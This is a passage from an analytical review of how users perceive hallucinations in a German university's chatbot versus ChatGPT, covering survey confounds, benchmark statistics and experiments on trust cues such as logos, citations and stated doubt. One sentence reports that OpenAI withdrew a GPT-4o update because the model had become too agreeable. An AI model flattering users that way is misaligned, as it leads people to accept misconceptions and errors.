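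The two surveys do not directly contradict each other. Yang and colleagues found especially high ratings for paid products such as ChatGPT Plus, while most of the Germans who used both chatbots had the free version of ChatGPT. Someone could also prefer a tool for its accuracy and still remember noticing more errors in it. But the Michigan result would be surprising if a university's name reliably made people think a chatbot was accurate.

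### Differences in how people used the chatbots

Of the 116 respondents, 19% used ChatGPT several times a day and 9.5% used the university's chatbot that often, so they had more chances to see ChatGPT make mistakes. Hannig and colleagues therefore tested whether the gap in perceived hallucinations depended on how often people used the chatbots. They found no significant dependence (p = 0.09), and the gap remained in a model that included frequency of use.

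This result makes it less likely that frequency of use explains the whole gap. If people's ratings rose with every error they saw, frequent users should have reported more hallucinations than occasional users, but there was no clear trend. People who keep finding errors may use a chatbot less, though, which could hide such a trend. The test was also not very sensitive, because it divided a small sample into six levels of use.

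The test also used people's current frequency of use, which is a poor measure of how many answers they had seen in total. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, about two years before the university introduced its chatbot, and it originally ran on GPT-3.5, a weaker model. A researcher who now uses both chatbots once a week may have used ChatGPT for years and may still remember the references it invented in 2023. The question about what people had "noticed" did not exclude such memories. They could explain some of the gap even if both chatbots were equally accurate in 2025 and users were equally attentive to both. They could also have affected people who used only ChatGPT, so that group's ratings do not rule out this explanation. Asking only about the past month would have reduced the problem.

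People also used ChatGPT more for private purposes than they did the university's chatbot. On a scale from 1 (private purposes) to 6 (study or work), the average was 5.48 for the university's chatbot and 3.32 for ChatGPT. The researchers had asked participants to consider only work and study, but people may not remember whether they saw a particular error there or in private use. Someone who caught ChatGPT inventing a restaurant's opening hours may still count that error when rating its reliability at work.

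Privacy could have affected which tasks people gave to each chatbot, even at work. One participant wrote that they always used the university's chatbot when concerned about sending content to ChatGPT. If many people did this, the university's chatbot would have received more of the confidential drafts and internal documents, which give a chatbot fewer chances to invent facts than factual questions do. But equal shares of participants used each chatbot to review or improve texts.

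### Other models, knowledge and question order

The university's chatbot let users choose among several models. Of the 116 people who used both chatbots, 48 had switched away from GPT-4o at least once, so some of their ratings may reflect other models. Switching does not explain the gap, however, which was slightly larger (3.10 against 3.86, *d* = −0.78) when Hannig and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 68 people who had never switched.

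The published averages imply a gap of only about 0.4 points among the 48 who had switched models. They rated ChatGPT much as other respondents did but reported more hallucinations from the university's chatbot. Some of the models they tried may have been less accurate. Using the menu may also have reminded them that the university had not built the models itself, which would fit the idea that branding matters. But people who experiment with models may also pay more attention to errors, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

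A short knowledge test gives better evidence of what participants believed about the chatbot. They judged five statements, including the false one that the university's chatbot offers models trained by the university. About 22% of the 116 participants got all five right, and 15% got none right. If the gap in noticed hallucinations came from a mistaken belief that the university had built or carefully adapted the model, it should have been smaller among people who knew the facts. Hannig and colleagues found no significant relationship between knowledge and the size of the gap. A misunderstanding about who made the model therefore does not seem to be the cause, though a logo or a missing reminder could still affect people who know better.

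The order of the questions is harder to dismiss. The university's survey software offered few options, so participants who rated both chatbots always rated the university's before ChatGPT. By the time they reached ChatGPT, they had spent several minutes thinking about invented facts and may have recalled more examples. They may also have used their first set of answers as a standard for the second. Either could have widened the gap. The order could not have affected people who rated only one chatbot, and among them the ratings of the two chatbots still differed by 0.35 points, so it probably does not explain the whole gap. Asking half of the participants about ChatGPT first would have shown how much the order mattered.

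### What the survey can say about the logo and the warning

This design could not isolate the effect of the logo or the warning, even with a larger sample and a better questionnaire, because the two always changed together. The chatbots also differed in age, features, privacy protections and typical use. Hannig and colleagues acknowledge that the design does not allow causal conclusions, but elsewhere in the paper they write that customizations influence users' trust.

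To separate the effects of branding and the missing warning, researchers could show people the same answers, including some known errors, and randomly assign them to an interface with the logo, the warning, both or neither. Random assignment would make the groups similar in their past experience with ChatGPT, and identical answers would rule out differences in accuracy. If people caught fewer errors when they saw the logo, with or without the warning, branding would be a cause. If they caught fewer only when the warning was absent, the missing warning would be the cause.

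## What the benchmark tests measured and how much they can bear

Users who notice fewer hallucinations in their university's chatbot than in ChatGPT may be right. To check, Hannig and colleagues tested both chatbots on two published benchmarks, TruthfulQA and HaluEval. On 50 TruthfulQA questions, the university's chatbot gave 25 hallucinated answers and ChatGPT gave 19, which the researchers read as a sign that users' impressions were miscalibrated. The test is too small to establish that the university's chatbot was worse, but the researchers measured no question-answering advantage that could explain why users noticed fewer of its errors.

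### TruthfulQA and the errors it provokes

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a popular misconception. One of them is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" The answer from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was that you may develop arthritis. Lin and colleagues count this claim as false, but many people believe it, so it is probably common in the text models learn from.

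The questions in TruthfulQA are deliberately hard. The researchers tested their first questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, leaving 437. They then used that experience to write another 380. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Any answer that asserts nothing false counts as truthful, including "No comment".

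An error rate of 38% or 50% on such questions does not mean that a chatbot is wrong that often in ordinary use. The test could still show which of two chatbots repeats more misconceptions. Users are unlikely to report these errors, because someone who believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis will see nothing wrong when a chatbot agrees.

People are more likely to notice an invented reference, because they may try to find the article, but TruthfulQA does not test for them. The university's chatbot could therefore repeat more popular misconceptions than ChatGPT but invent fewer references. In that case, both the benchmark result and users' reports of noticing fewer made-up facts would be correct.

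### Twenty-five errors against nineteen

Hannig and colleagues used 19 questions on education and science and 31 from other categories. The error rates were 50% for the university's chatbot and 38% for ChatGPT, a gap of 12 percentage points. The simplest test of this gap treats the two sets of answers as independent samples and uses the overall error rate, 44 out of 100:

z = (0.50 − 0.38) / √(0.44 × 0.56 × 2/50) ≈ 1.2

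This corresponds to p ≈ 0.23, so two equally accurate chatbots would differ by at least this much in about 23% of such tests. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from the university's chatbot being about 7 points better than ChatGPT to it being about 31 points worse. The university's chatbot did worse in both groups of questions, but this adds little evidence because both groups come from the same small sample.

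A paired test would be more suitable because both chatbots answered the same questions. It uses only the questions that one chatbot got right and the other got wrong. The published totals do not include the number of these questions, but they imply that the questions only the university's chatbot got wrong outnumbered those only ChatGPT got wrong by six.

If the university's chatbot got the same 19 questions wrong as ChatGPT, plus six more, then the two differed on six questions and ChatGPT did better on all of them, which gives p ≈ 0.03. If ChatGPT alone got just one question wrong, the split becomes seven to one and p rises to 0.07. The result would therefore reach the usual 5% standard only if all of ChatGPT's errors were shared. Some overlap is likely, because both chatbots used GPT-4o, but only the individual answers could show how much.

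A larger test would have been feasible. Researchers would need roughly 270 questions for each chatbot, or a third of TruthfulQA, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 12 points. Using all 817 questions would have reduced the margin of error from about 19 points to about 5.

A gap of only six answers is small enough for minor problems with the test to matter. Lin and colleagues had two outside researchers check samples of the questions, and the researchers' answers conflicted with the reference answers in 6% to 7% of cases. That would be about three questions in 50, although Lin and colleagues suspect that some of the conflicts were the researchers' own mistakes. ChatGPT also ran at a higher temperature than the university's chatbot, so its answers would vary more between attempts, and a second run might have given a different count.

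The two chatbots may not have used the same version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes to ChatGPT's version on March 27 and April 25, 2025. On April 29, OpenAI withdrew the latest update because the model had become too agreeable, which could plausibly make it endorse more misconceptions. In March, the company had said that a dated version for outside developers would get that month's improvements some weeks later. The university reached GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud, so its version could have differed from ChatGPT's, and the result of the comparison could have depended on the day of the test.

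### How many errors users would have had to miss

Suppose the measured error rates held in everyday use and users never suspected a correct answer. The university's chatbot would then get fewer reports than ChatGPT only if users were less than 76% as likely to notice its errors as they were to notice ChatGPT's (0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76). If they noticed half of ChatGPT's errors, for example, they would have to notice fewer than 38% of the university chatbot's.

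That would be a large effect for a logo or a missing warning. But the calculation depends on error rates that the test measured only roughly. If the two chatbots were equally accurate, even a slight drop in how often users noticed errors would explain their ranking. If the university's chatbot was a few points better, users ranked the two correctly and there is no drop to explain. The confidence interval includes all of these possibilities, so the benchmark cannot establish that users were less vigilant, or by how much.

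### HaluEval tests the chatbot as a judge

HaluEval measures the ability to recognize hallucinations. To create it, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) instructed an early version of ChatGPT to write false answers that sounded plausible. ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question and then picked the more convincing one. For example, one question is about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The right answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party".

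In the test, a model receives a question with either the right answer or a false one, chosen at random, and must judge whether the answer is hallucinated. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. The early ChatGPT reached 62.59%, even though it had written the false answers itself. When given relevant facts from Wikipedia, it reached 76.83%.

Hannig and colleagues ran 10,000 of these questions through both chatbots. The last row of the table is a calculation from their figures.

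| Measure | University's chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all judgments that were right) | 0.7190 | 0.7011 |
| Recall (share of hallucinated answers that the chatbot flagged) | 0.8807 | 0.8472 |
| Precision (share of flagged answers that were hallucinated) | 0.6671 | 0.6564 |
| Share of correct answers that the chatbot wrongly flagged | about 0.44 | about 0.44 |

If half of the 10,000 answers were hallucinated, the university's chatbot flagged about 4,400 of those 5,000. These were two thirds of everything it flagged (its precision), so it must also have flagged about 2,200 of the 5,000 correct answers, or 44%. The same calculation gives an almost identical result for ChatGPT. It is safe to assume that half were hallucinated, because the random choice would produce an even split and the published figures are consistent only if the split was nearly even.

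Both chatbots therefore tended to flag correct answers as hallucinated. Suppose a student asked the university's chatbot to check 100 answers of this kind, 10 of them hallucinated. It would flag about 9 of the 10, along with about 40 of the 90 correct ones, so fewer than one in five of the flagged answers would actually be hallucinated. The benchmark had enough questions that the university chatbot's lead over ChatGPT is unlikely to be due to chance, but the lead is less than two percentage points of accuracy.

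In this test, the chatbots judged short answers that another model had written in 2023. No users took part, so the result is not evidence about whether users notice errors. Hannig and colleagues describe the university's chatbot as better at "hallucination detection", which a reader could mistake for a finding that people detect more hallucinations when they use it. The result also does not show that the chatbot makes fewer errors itself, because it does not normally check its answers this way before displaying them.

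### Why no chatbot has a single hallucination rate

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, built a benchmark called AuthenHallu from real conversations, rather than trick questions, that people had with 25 language models between April and August 2023. They judged 251 of 800 answers, or 31.4%, to be hallucinated. The rate was 60% both for math and number problems and for questions about dates and times, so someone who used these models mainly for calculations would have seen hallucinations much more often than the average suggests.

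The 31.4% also depends on what counts as a hallucination. It includes 85 answers that did not fit the user's request. In one, a user asked how to make amphetamines and the model described the drug instead. Few users would say the chatbot had made up a fact. Only 157 of the 800 answers, about 20%, contradicted established facts.

Three trained annotators independently labeled the first half of the conversations and often disagreed. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Ren and colleagues left out stories and computer code, which are hard to judge objectively, so their figure does not cover everything people did with chatbots in 2023. The models are also now long out of date.

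The more recent *ToolHACE* (October 2026) defines hallucination more narrowly. It covers chatbots that look up information with software tools, and it counts an answer as hallucinated if it conflicts with what the tool returned, for instance if the tool returned "Gonzaga" and the chatbot answered "Miami". An answer that repeated a tool's mistake would not count as a hallucination. Google's AI Overview might have passed such a test when it repeated an April Fools' joke it had found online, but its users still received false information.

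For long answers, the error rate also depends on whether researchers count false statements or answers that contain at least one. *HalluLens* (2025) describes a benchmark that reports both. The two rates can differ widely for the same chatbot. If every answer contains 20 statements and each statement has an independent 5% chance of being false, about 64% of answers will contain an error.

The choice of questions can matter just as much. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. They kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. GPT-4o got 60.8% of the questions wrong, a rate that is high partly because of this selection. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025)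 reports that o4-mini, a later model, got 75.0% of SimpleQA wrong but only 36.1% of PersonQA, a set of questions about people. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* says both sets "aim to elicit hallucinations", so neither is a sample of what people ordinarily ask.

Models can also lower their error rates by declining to answer. The table shows results on SimpleQA. The first two rows come from Wei and colleagues, and the other two from Kalai and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the others.

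| Model | Correct | No answer | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 61% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% | 76% |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, gave about a third as many wrong answers as GPT-4o, but a larger share of the answers it gave were wrong. Which model hallucinates more depends on whether the rate includes the questions that a model declined. A user would probably notice fewer hallucinations from Claude 3 Haiku, and that impression would be accurate even though the model answered far fewer questions correctly.

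Web search can change a single model's hallucination rate. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in 2025. On three sets of prompts that call for longer answers, its reasoning version had hallucination rates of 1.1%, 1.4% and 3.7% without search (OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*) and 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0% with it (OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*). The gap between these rates and GPT-4o's 60.8% on SimpleQA does not measure progress, because the tests used different kinds of questions.

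### Whether free ChatGPT accounts used a weaker model

These influences matter for the German survey because the two chatbots differed in ways that the benchmark test may have missed. The most important difference may be the type of account. Most people who rated both chatbots had free ChatGPT accounts, which did not always give them access to GPT-4o.

In *New limitation for ChatGPT (free tier)?*, a forum user called Rosika quoted OpenAI's help page from that period. Free users could use GPT-4o only a limited number of times in five hours. After that, OpenAI invited them to continue with a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, or pay. Rosika had at one point been locked out altogether, but later saw a notice that responses would "use another model" until the limit reset.

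According to OpenAI's release notes, GPT-4.1 mini became the fallback model for free users on May 14, 2025, two days after the survey closed. BGR (2025), a technology news site, reported that day that the fallback had previously been GPT-4o mini. Free users who reached the limit during the survey therefore probably received some answers from GPT-4o mini.

Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini got 90.5% of the hard factual questions in SimpleQA wrong, compared with 60.8% for GPT-4o. If a free user got a fifth of their answers from GPT-4o mini, ChatGPT would have been wrong on about 67% of questions like these (0.8 × 60.8 + 0.2 × 90.5), 6 points more than GPT-4o alone. The university's chatbot started every chat with GPT-4o by default.

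Some of the extra hallucinations that people noticed in ChatGPT may therefore have been real. The test by Hannig and colleagues could not have detected this, because it compared the two chatbots while both ran on GPT-4o. A free user who reached the limit most days was using a less accurate product than the one tested.

Nobody has reported how often participants reached the limit, but the survey allows a rough check. Paying users had higher limits, so they should have noticed fewer hallucinations if the fallback model was an important cause. Among people who used only ChatGPT, the published averages imply a perceived hallucination score of about 3.66 for the 41 who paid and 3.77 for the 176 who did not. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small and has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so it is compatible both with no effect and with one as large as the 0.35-point gap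 between people who used only ChatGPT and people who used only the university's chatbot. Paying users may also have asked harder questions, which would hide some of the benefit.

The university chatbot's temperature of 0, which makes a model always choose the most likely next word, may have given it another advantage. *HalluLens* cites an experiment in which the hallucination rate rose from 26% to 34% when models could instead choose among several likely words. But ChatGPT could search the web, which would have helped it with factual questions. The net effect of these differences on the chatbots' relative accuracy would depend on what people asked and how often ChatGPT used search.

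Researchers can no longer repeat the comparison with the same products. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August 2026 it promised free users unlimited everyday text messages in its *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*. A new test would have to compare current versions of both chatbots, ideally using real questions from students and staff and the type of account most of them use.

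## Experiments on cues that raise trust: brands, source labels, citations and length

The two chatbots in the German survey differed in more than their logos, so the survey could not isolate the logo's effect. Experiments can do this by showing people the same answers under randomly assigned labels.

Researchers have tested how citations, explanations and "AI" labels affect trust, but hardly ever the name of the organization behind a chatbot. There seems to be no published experiment in which one group saw a chatbot's answers under a university's crest and another saw the same answers without it. Blanchard and colleagues likewise found few data on chatbots backed by organizations.

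### Who appears to be speaking

In the closest test so far, *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) showed 61 community health workers in rural India mock-ups of four WhatsApp chatbots that gave the same advice. One had the health department's emblem as its picture and used phrases such as "As per Health Department guidelines". Another presented the advice as the story of a fellow health worker, and a third as what most health workers in the area do. The fourth, a neutral version with a picture of a robot, gave only the information.

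The official version was the least popular. When the workers chose between pairs of chatbots, the odds of choosing it were 0.4 times those of choosing the neutral one, compared with 7.4 times for the fellow worker's stories. The researchers then showed each worker four answers, some wrong, and asked whether she would follow the advice. Workers often accepted wrong advice when it came as a fellow worker's story. They accepted it less often in the official voice, because its formal tone led them to pause and cross-check.

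This is the opposite of what Hannig and colleagues would expect from a university's logo, but the experiment did not test a logo alone. The official version also had a different name and different wording, and it attributed its advice to the department's guidelines. The participants averaged about 15 years of experience, and the questions came from the curriculum the government uses to train them, so many could probably tell that the department would not advise them to give up when a family refuses a hospital birth. A student who asks a university's chatbot about the Thirty Years' War has no official position to compare the answer with. The workers also made only 244 judgments in all, which leaves about 30 wrong answers for each version and a margin of error of almost 20 percentage points.

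A much larger British trial found little difference in trust between chatbot designs. In November 2023, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organization, asked about 5,000 people to find government information using either no chatbot or one of four chatbot designs. BIT (2024) reports that 89% to 92% of each group found the information trustworthy. The figure was already 92% without a chatbot, so no design could have raised it much.

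People with access to a chatbot were more likely to trust AI in general (63% against 56%), whether or not they used it. BIT suggests that seeing an AI tool on a government website may make people trust it more, or that they may have liked having an easier task. The trial could not separate these explanations because none of its designs varied the organization.

A label that claims expertise can also fail to raise trust. In July 2025, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, 2026) told 1,502 US adults that some health advice came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, with the source chosen at random. They described ChatGPT as not built for clinical use. On a 1-to-5 scale, people rated the credibility of the advice at 3.53 for the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT.

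The difference between the two AI sources could easily be chance (p = 0.68). Judging by the published standard errors, the specialist label raised credibility by at most 0.06 points, so this null result is fairly informative. Inattention does not explain it, because the researchers excluded anyone who could not name the source. But the AI nurse did not belong to a named hospital, and a hospital's reputation might raise credibility more than a job title does.

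The label may also have affected some people differently from others. People more skeptical of conventional medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but their skepticism was not clearly related to their ratings of ChatGPT. A university's name could likewise reassure some users and put off others, leaving little change on average.

Other studies measure how much people trust an organization, but not how its name affects their trust in a chatbot. Participants in a Singapore study, *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024), rated their trust in information from the government at 5.45 out of 7 and from AI systems at 4.51. Trust in a government chatbot might be near either figure or in between. In *Building trust through messaging and new e government services in Kenya*, Chen, Kombo and colleagues (2026) told randomly chosen groups that a firm, the government or a partnership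 of the two was providing a new web portal. A similar design could test the effect of putting an organization's name on a chatbot, but they studied trust in government and use of the portal, not whether people noticed errors.

Nordheim and colleagues' earlier work on customer-service chatbots is correlational. Customers who trust a company may trust its chatbot for that reason, but good service from the chatbot could also have improved their opinion of the company. Some people may simply be more trusting of both.

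### The label "AI"

In the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, the human nurse scored 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than either AI source for the same advice. The content mattered about as much as the source, with accurate but counterintuitive advice scoring 0.34 points lower than advice people would expect.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found a similar penalty in an experiment with 4,927 people representative of US adults. Everyone read answers from Google's AI Overviews to questions such as how often adults need vaccines. The researchers presented the answers to some people as AI-generated and to others as ordinary search results. People who believed that AI had written the answers trusted them less and were less willing to share them. The effect on trust is less certain than the effect on sharing, because it was the only result whose statistical significance changed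 when the researchers checked their findings by repeatedly reshuffling the group assignments.

A small study at the University of Cincinnati suggests that people may also use an answer's quality to guess its source. Seven doctoral nursing students submitted statistical questions about their projects and received unlabeled answers from a professor, a graduate assistant and a custom chatbot. They rated the chatbot's answers highest, but when asked to guess which answers came from the chatbot, they picked the ones they had rated lowest. The university's report is headlined *Students prefer AI chatbots, until they know it is one*, but because the answers were unlabeled, the study did not test whether an AI label lowers ratings. It also had too few participants to support a general conclusion.

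The guesses still suggest another explanation for the German result. Someone who uses two chatbots may remember an invented reference but not which chatbot produced it. If they consider ChatGPT less reliable, they may blame it, just as the nursing students attributed the worst answers to the source they expected to be worst. Users would then report fewer errors from the university's chatbot, even if they had noticed them at the time. No one has tested this, and it could not explain the gap among people who used only one chatbot.

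### Longer explanations and expressions of doubt

Besides changing a chatbot's label, organizations can use a system prompt to make its answers longer or more hesitant. Steyvers and colleagues tested how length and hesitancy affect what people believe.

The researchers first measured the models' confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability that GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, a Google model, gave to each of the four options. For trivia questions, they asked GPT-4o mini whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". The models then explained their answers, and participants judged the answers from these explanations without seeing the probabilities.

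The table shows the average gap between stated probability and actual accuracy, in percentage points. The last column is for explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence.

| Model and questions | Model's own probabilities | Users, ordinary explanations | Users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
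| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 |

With ordinary explanations, users' calibration was much worse than the models' on multiple-choice questions but only slightly worse on trivia. The two question types were tested with different models, so the question type, the model or both could explain the difference. GPT-4o mini also tended to underestimate its own accuracy, which made its calibration easier to match.

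In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure the model sounded. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third type gave no reasons and only stated how sure the model was, in about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." The researchers had fixed each answer before the model wrote the explanation, so a longer explanation could not make the answer more accurate. People still had more confidence in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and they had the least confidence in answers with no reasons.

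Longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have rated the right answer higher about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the nine-word versions, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the models had been told to sound sure or unsure regardless of whether their answers were likely to be right.

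Expressions of doubt strongly affected how likely people thought an answer was to be correct. They gave the lowest probabilities to answers that began with "I am not sure", higher ones to "I am somewhat sure" and the highest to "I am sure". Such wording is useful if it reflects how likely the model is to be right, but dangerous otherwise.

To estimate the benefit of accurate wording, the researchers kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For all three models, users became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their success rate in comparing one right and one wrong answer rose from about 59–60% with ordinary explanations to 65–69%.

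No participant used a chatbot that always matched its wording to its confidence. The researchers also chose the cutoffs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to get the best results from the same data, which makes the improvement look larger. But for GPT-3.5, the average gap across all the cutoffs they tried was still smaller than with ordinary explanations (20.3 points against 26.4).

Better calibration did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves and agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if people have no better answer and can't look it up.

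### Explanations, sources and contradictions

People might do better when they can look things up. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them the answers of a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

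| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones in the first row because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. The overall level of agreement is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, but the differences between rows are informative.

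Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Participants wanted to ask a follow-up question about 65% of the wrong answers that came without an explanation or sources, but only 28% of those that came with an explanation. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete but, unlike a source, doesn't make it easier to check.

Showing sources without an explanation increased agreement with right answers by about 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10, but people still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. When they saw both sources and an explanation, they agreed with wrong answers at almost the same rate as when they saw the answer alone.

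Contradictions within an explanation may also have made people more skeptical. One of Theta's responses included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. But the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random. They found them in three of the twelve wrong explanations, and those three questions may have been easier for other reasons.

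An attentive reader can catch such errors without outside knowledge, but the experiment suggests that many people miss them even when there is no logo to reassure them.

### Why citations can both help and mislead

Other experiments make citations look much less helpful. Li and Aral randomly added references to some AI-generated search answers. The references increased trust and willingness to share just as much when the links were broken or invented as when the references were valid. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people also trusted a chatbot's answers more when they included citations. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park summarize earlier research as showing that even irrelevant citations can have this effect.

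These findings are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, partly because the researchers measured different things. Li and Aral asked people how accurate, believable and trustworthy a text seemed, while Kim and colleagues also recorded whether people adopted wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' second experiment, sources raised the average rating for how well a wrong answer was justified from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, but reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. With ratings alone, the researchers would have wrongly concluded that sources made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

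The quality of the sources matters too. Kim and colleagues used real, relevant web pages that were mostly accurate, so anyone who opened one had a good chance of finding the right answer. An invented reference can look just as convincing, but users have nothing to check the answer against, and those who click on it will at best discover that something is wrong.

A citation is therefore a cue for people who see it and a tool for people who open it. Suppose that citations make those who don't open them 5 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer, and those who do 20 points less likely. If *c* is the share who open them, the overall change in points is:

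change in acceptance = 5(1 − *c*) − 20*c*

In this invented example, acceptance of wrong answers rises by 2.5 points if 10% of people open the citations, doesn't change if 20% do, and falls by 5 points if 40% do. The same citations could therefore help a population that often opens them and harm one that rarely does.

Many people rarely open the sources a chatbot provides. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, and people opened at least one on only about a quarter of the occasions when sources were available. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them.

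However, the data do not fit the formula neatly. When Theta was wrong, participants without sources were right only 19.5% of the time, slightly less often than those who had sources but did not open them. The results therefore don't suggest that unopened sources made people more gullible. But participants chose whether to click, and those who did not may have been more likely to know the answer already. Assigning some participants to open the sources would give a better estimate.

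More people might check a chatbot's sources if it expresses doubt. In a pilot experiment with six people, Sohn and colleagues had a chatbot begin some answers with "I'm not sure". Participants opened the source 70% of the time after this phrase and 30% of the time without it. After opening a source, they adopted about 58% of answers when the source supported them and 16% when it was unrelated. The sample is too small for these results to do much more than justify a larger experiment.

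Highlighting doubtful passages seems to have a less specific effect. Li and Aral marked low-confidence parts of some answers in orange and, in one version, also marked high-confidence parts in green. Both versions reduced trust, and people spent less time on the highlighted answers. The color may have made readers doubt the whole answer instead of checking the doubtful part.

### From single answers to an institution's logo

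A university's crest on a chatbot may raise trust, as invented references do, but it gives users nothing to check an answer against. The crest also looks the same above right and wrong answers, so it can make users more confident in all of the chatbot's answers but cannot help them tell which are false. Length, contradictions and expressions of doubt could help with that because they vary from one answer to the next.

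These experiments do not show that a university crest raises trust as much as references do. References appear to offer evidence for a particular claim, while a crest only shows who provides the service. The specialist label "AI nurse" did not raise credibility, and the health department's emblem and official wording made health workers more cautious. A crest might also make the label "AI" less damaging to trust if users see the answers as information from the university. An effect on trust is therefore plausible, but the experiments do not establish its size or even its direction.

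Length could also matter in the German case. The two chatbots had different system prompts, and if the university's chatbot gave longer explanations, users might have believed more of its errors regardless of the logo.

Even a clear effect on trust would not show that users notice fewer hallucinations. People's ratings of an answer and their belief in it can diverge, as they did when Kim and colleagues added sources. The number of errors people notice is a separate outcome from both.

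Few experiments measure whether users notice errors. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) comes closer than most, with an experiment on labels that indicate how factual a chatbot's answer is. Participants rated the answer's accuracy, then learned the correct answer and rated their trust again. These ratings can show whether people believed an error and how they reacted when they found out. But the researchers revealed the error, so the second rating does not show whether participants would have noticed it on their own.

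Most of these experiments also ask people to judge every answer, which reminds them that it could be wrong. A student finishing an essay gets no such reminder. If a logo works by making people forget to doubt, an experiment that keeps asking how accurate the answers are could hide the effect. A better test would give people an ordinary task, such as writing a summary with a chatbot's help, plant errors in the chatbot's answers, and record which errors people correct before anyone mentions accuracy.

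## Surveys and usage records: whether users doubt and check answers

If a university's logo or a missing warning makes people less careful, we would expect them to question or check fewer of the chatbot's answers. In surveys, most people say they check at least some of what a chatbot tells them. In the most detailed record of actual use, people checked wrong answers no more often than right ones, and many checked either every answer or none. These studies did not test branding, but they help explain how people can report being careful and still miss errors.

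### Researchers mostly assume doubt and checking

None of the eighteen studies in the review by Blanchard and colleagues examined both skepticism and verification, so none could follow users from doubting an answer to checking it to deciding whether to use it. The two studies listed under skepticism measured it indirectly. One recorded how often people disagreed with an AI's suggestions about nutrition, and the other recorded how well people chose a car and how much they searched first. But someone might disagree with a suggestion because they already know a better answer, or search more because they enjoy comparing cars.

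Blanchard and colleagues suggest that organizations might lower skepticism by describing a chatbot as reliable or already vetted, which invites people to treat its answers as checked. But they also cite research in which people rarely asked themselves whether a statement was true unless something prompted them to. If people seldom question any chatbot's answers, an institution's branding cannot reduce their skepticism by much.

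To show that an organization's chatbot lowers scrutiny, researchers would have to compare it with something else, such as ordinary web search. Blanchard and colleagues write that this evidence does not yet exist.

### What people say about checking

Ryser and colleagues asked 187 users of language models how hallucinations had affected their trust. Trust was unchanged for 49%, while 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one.

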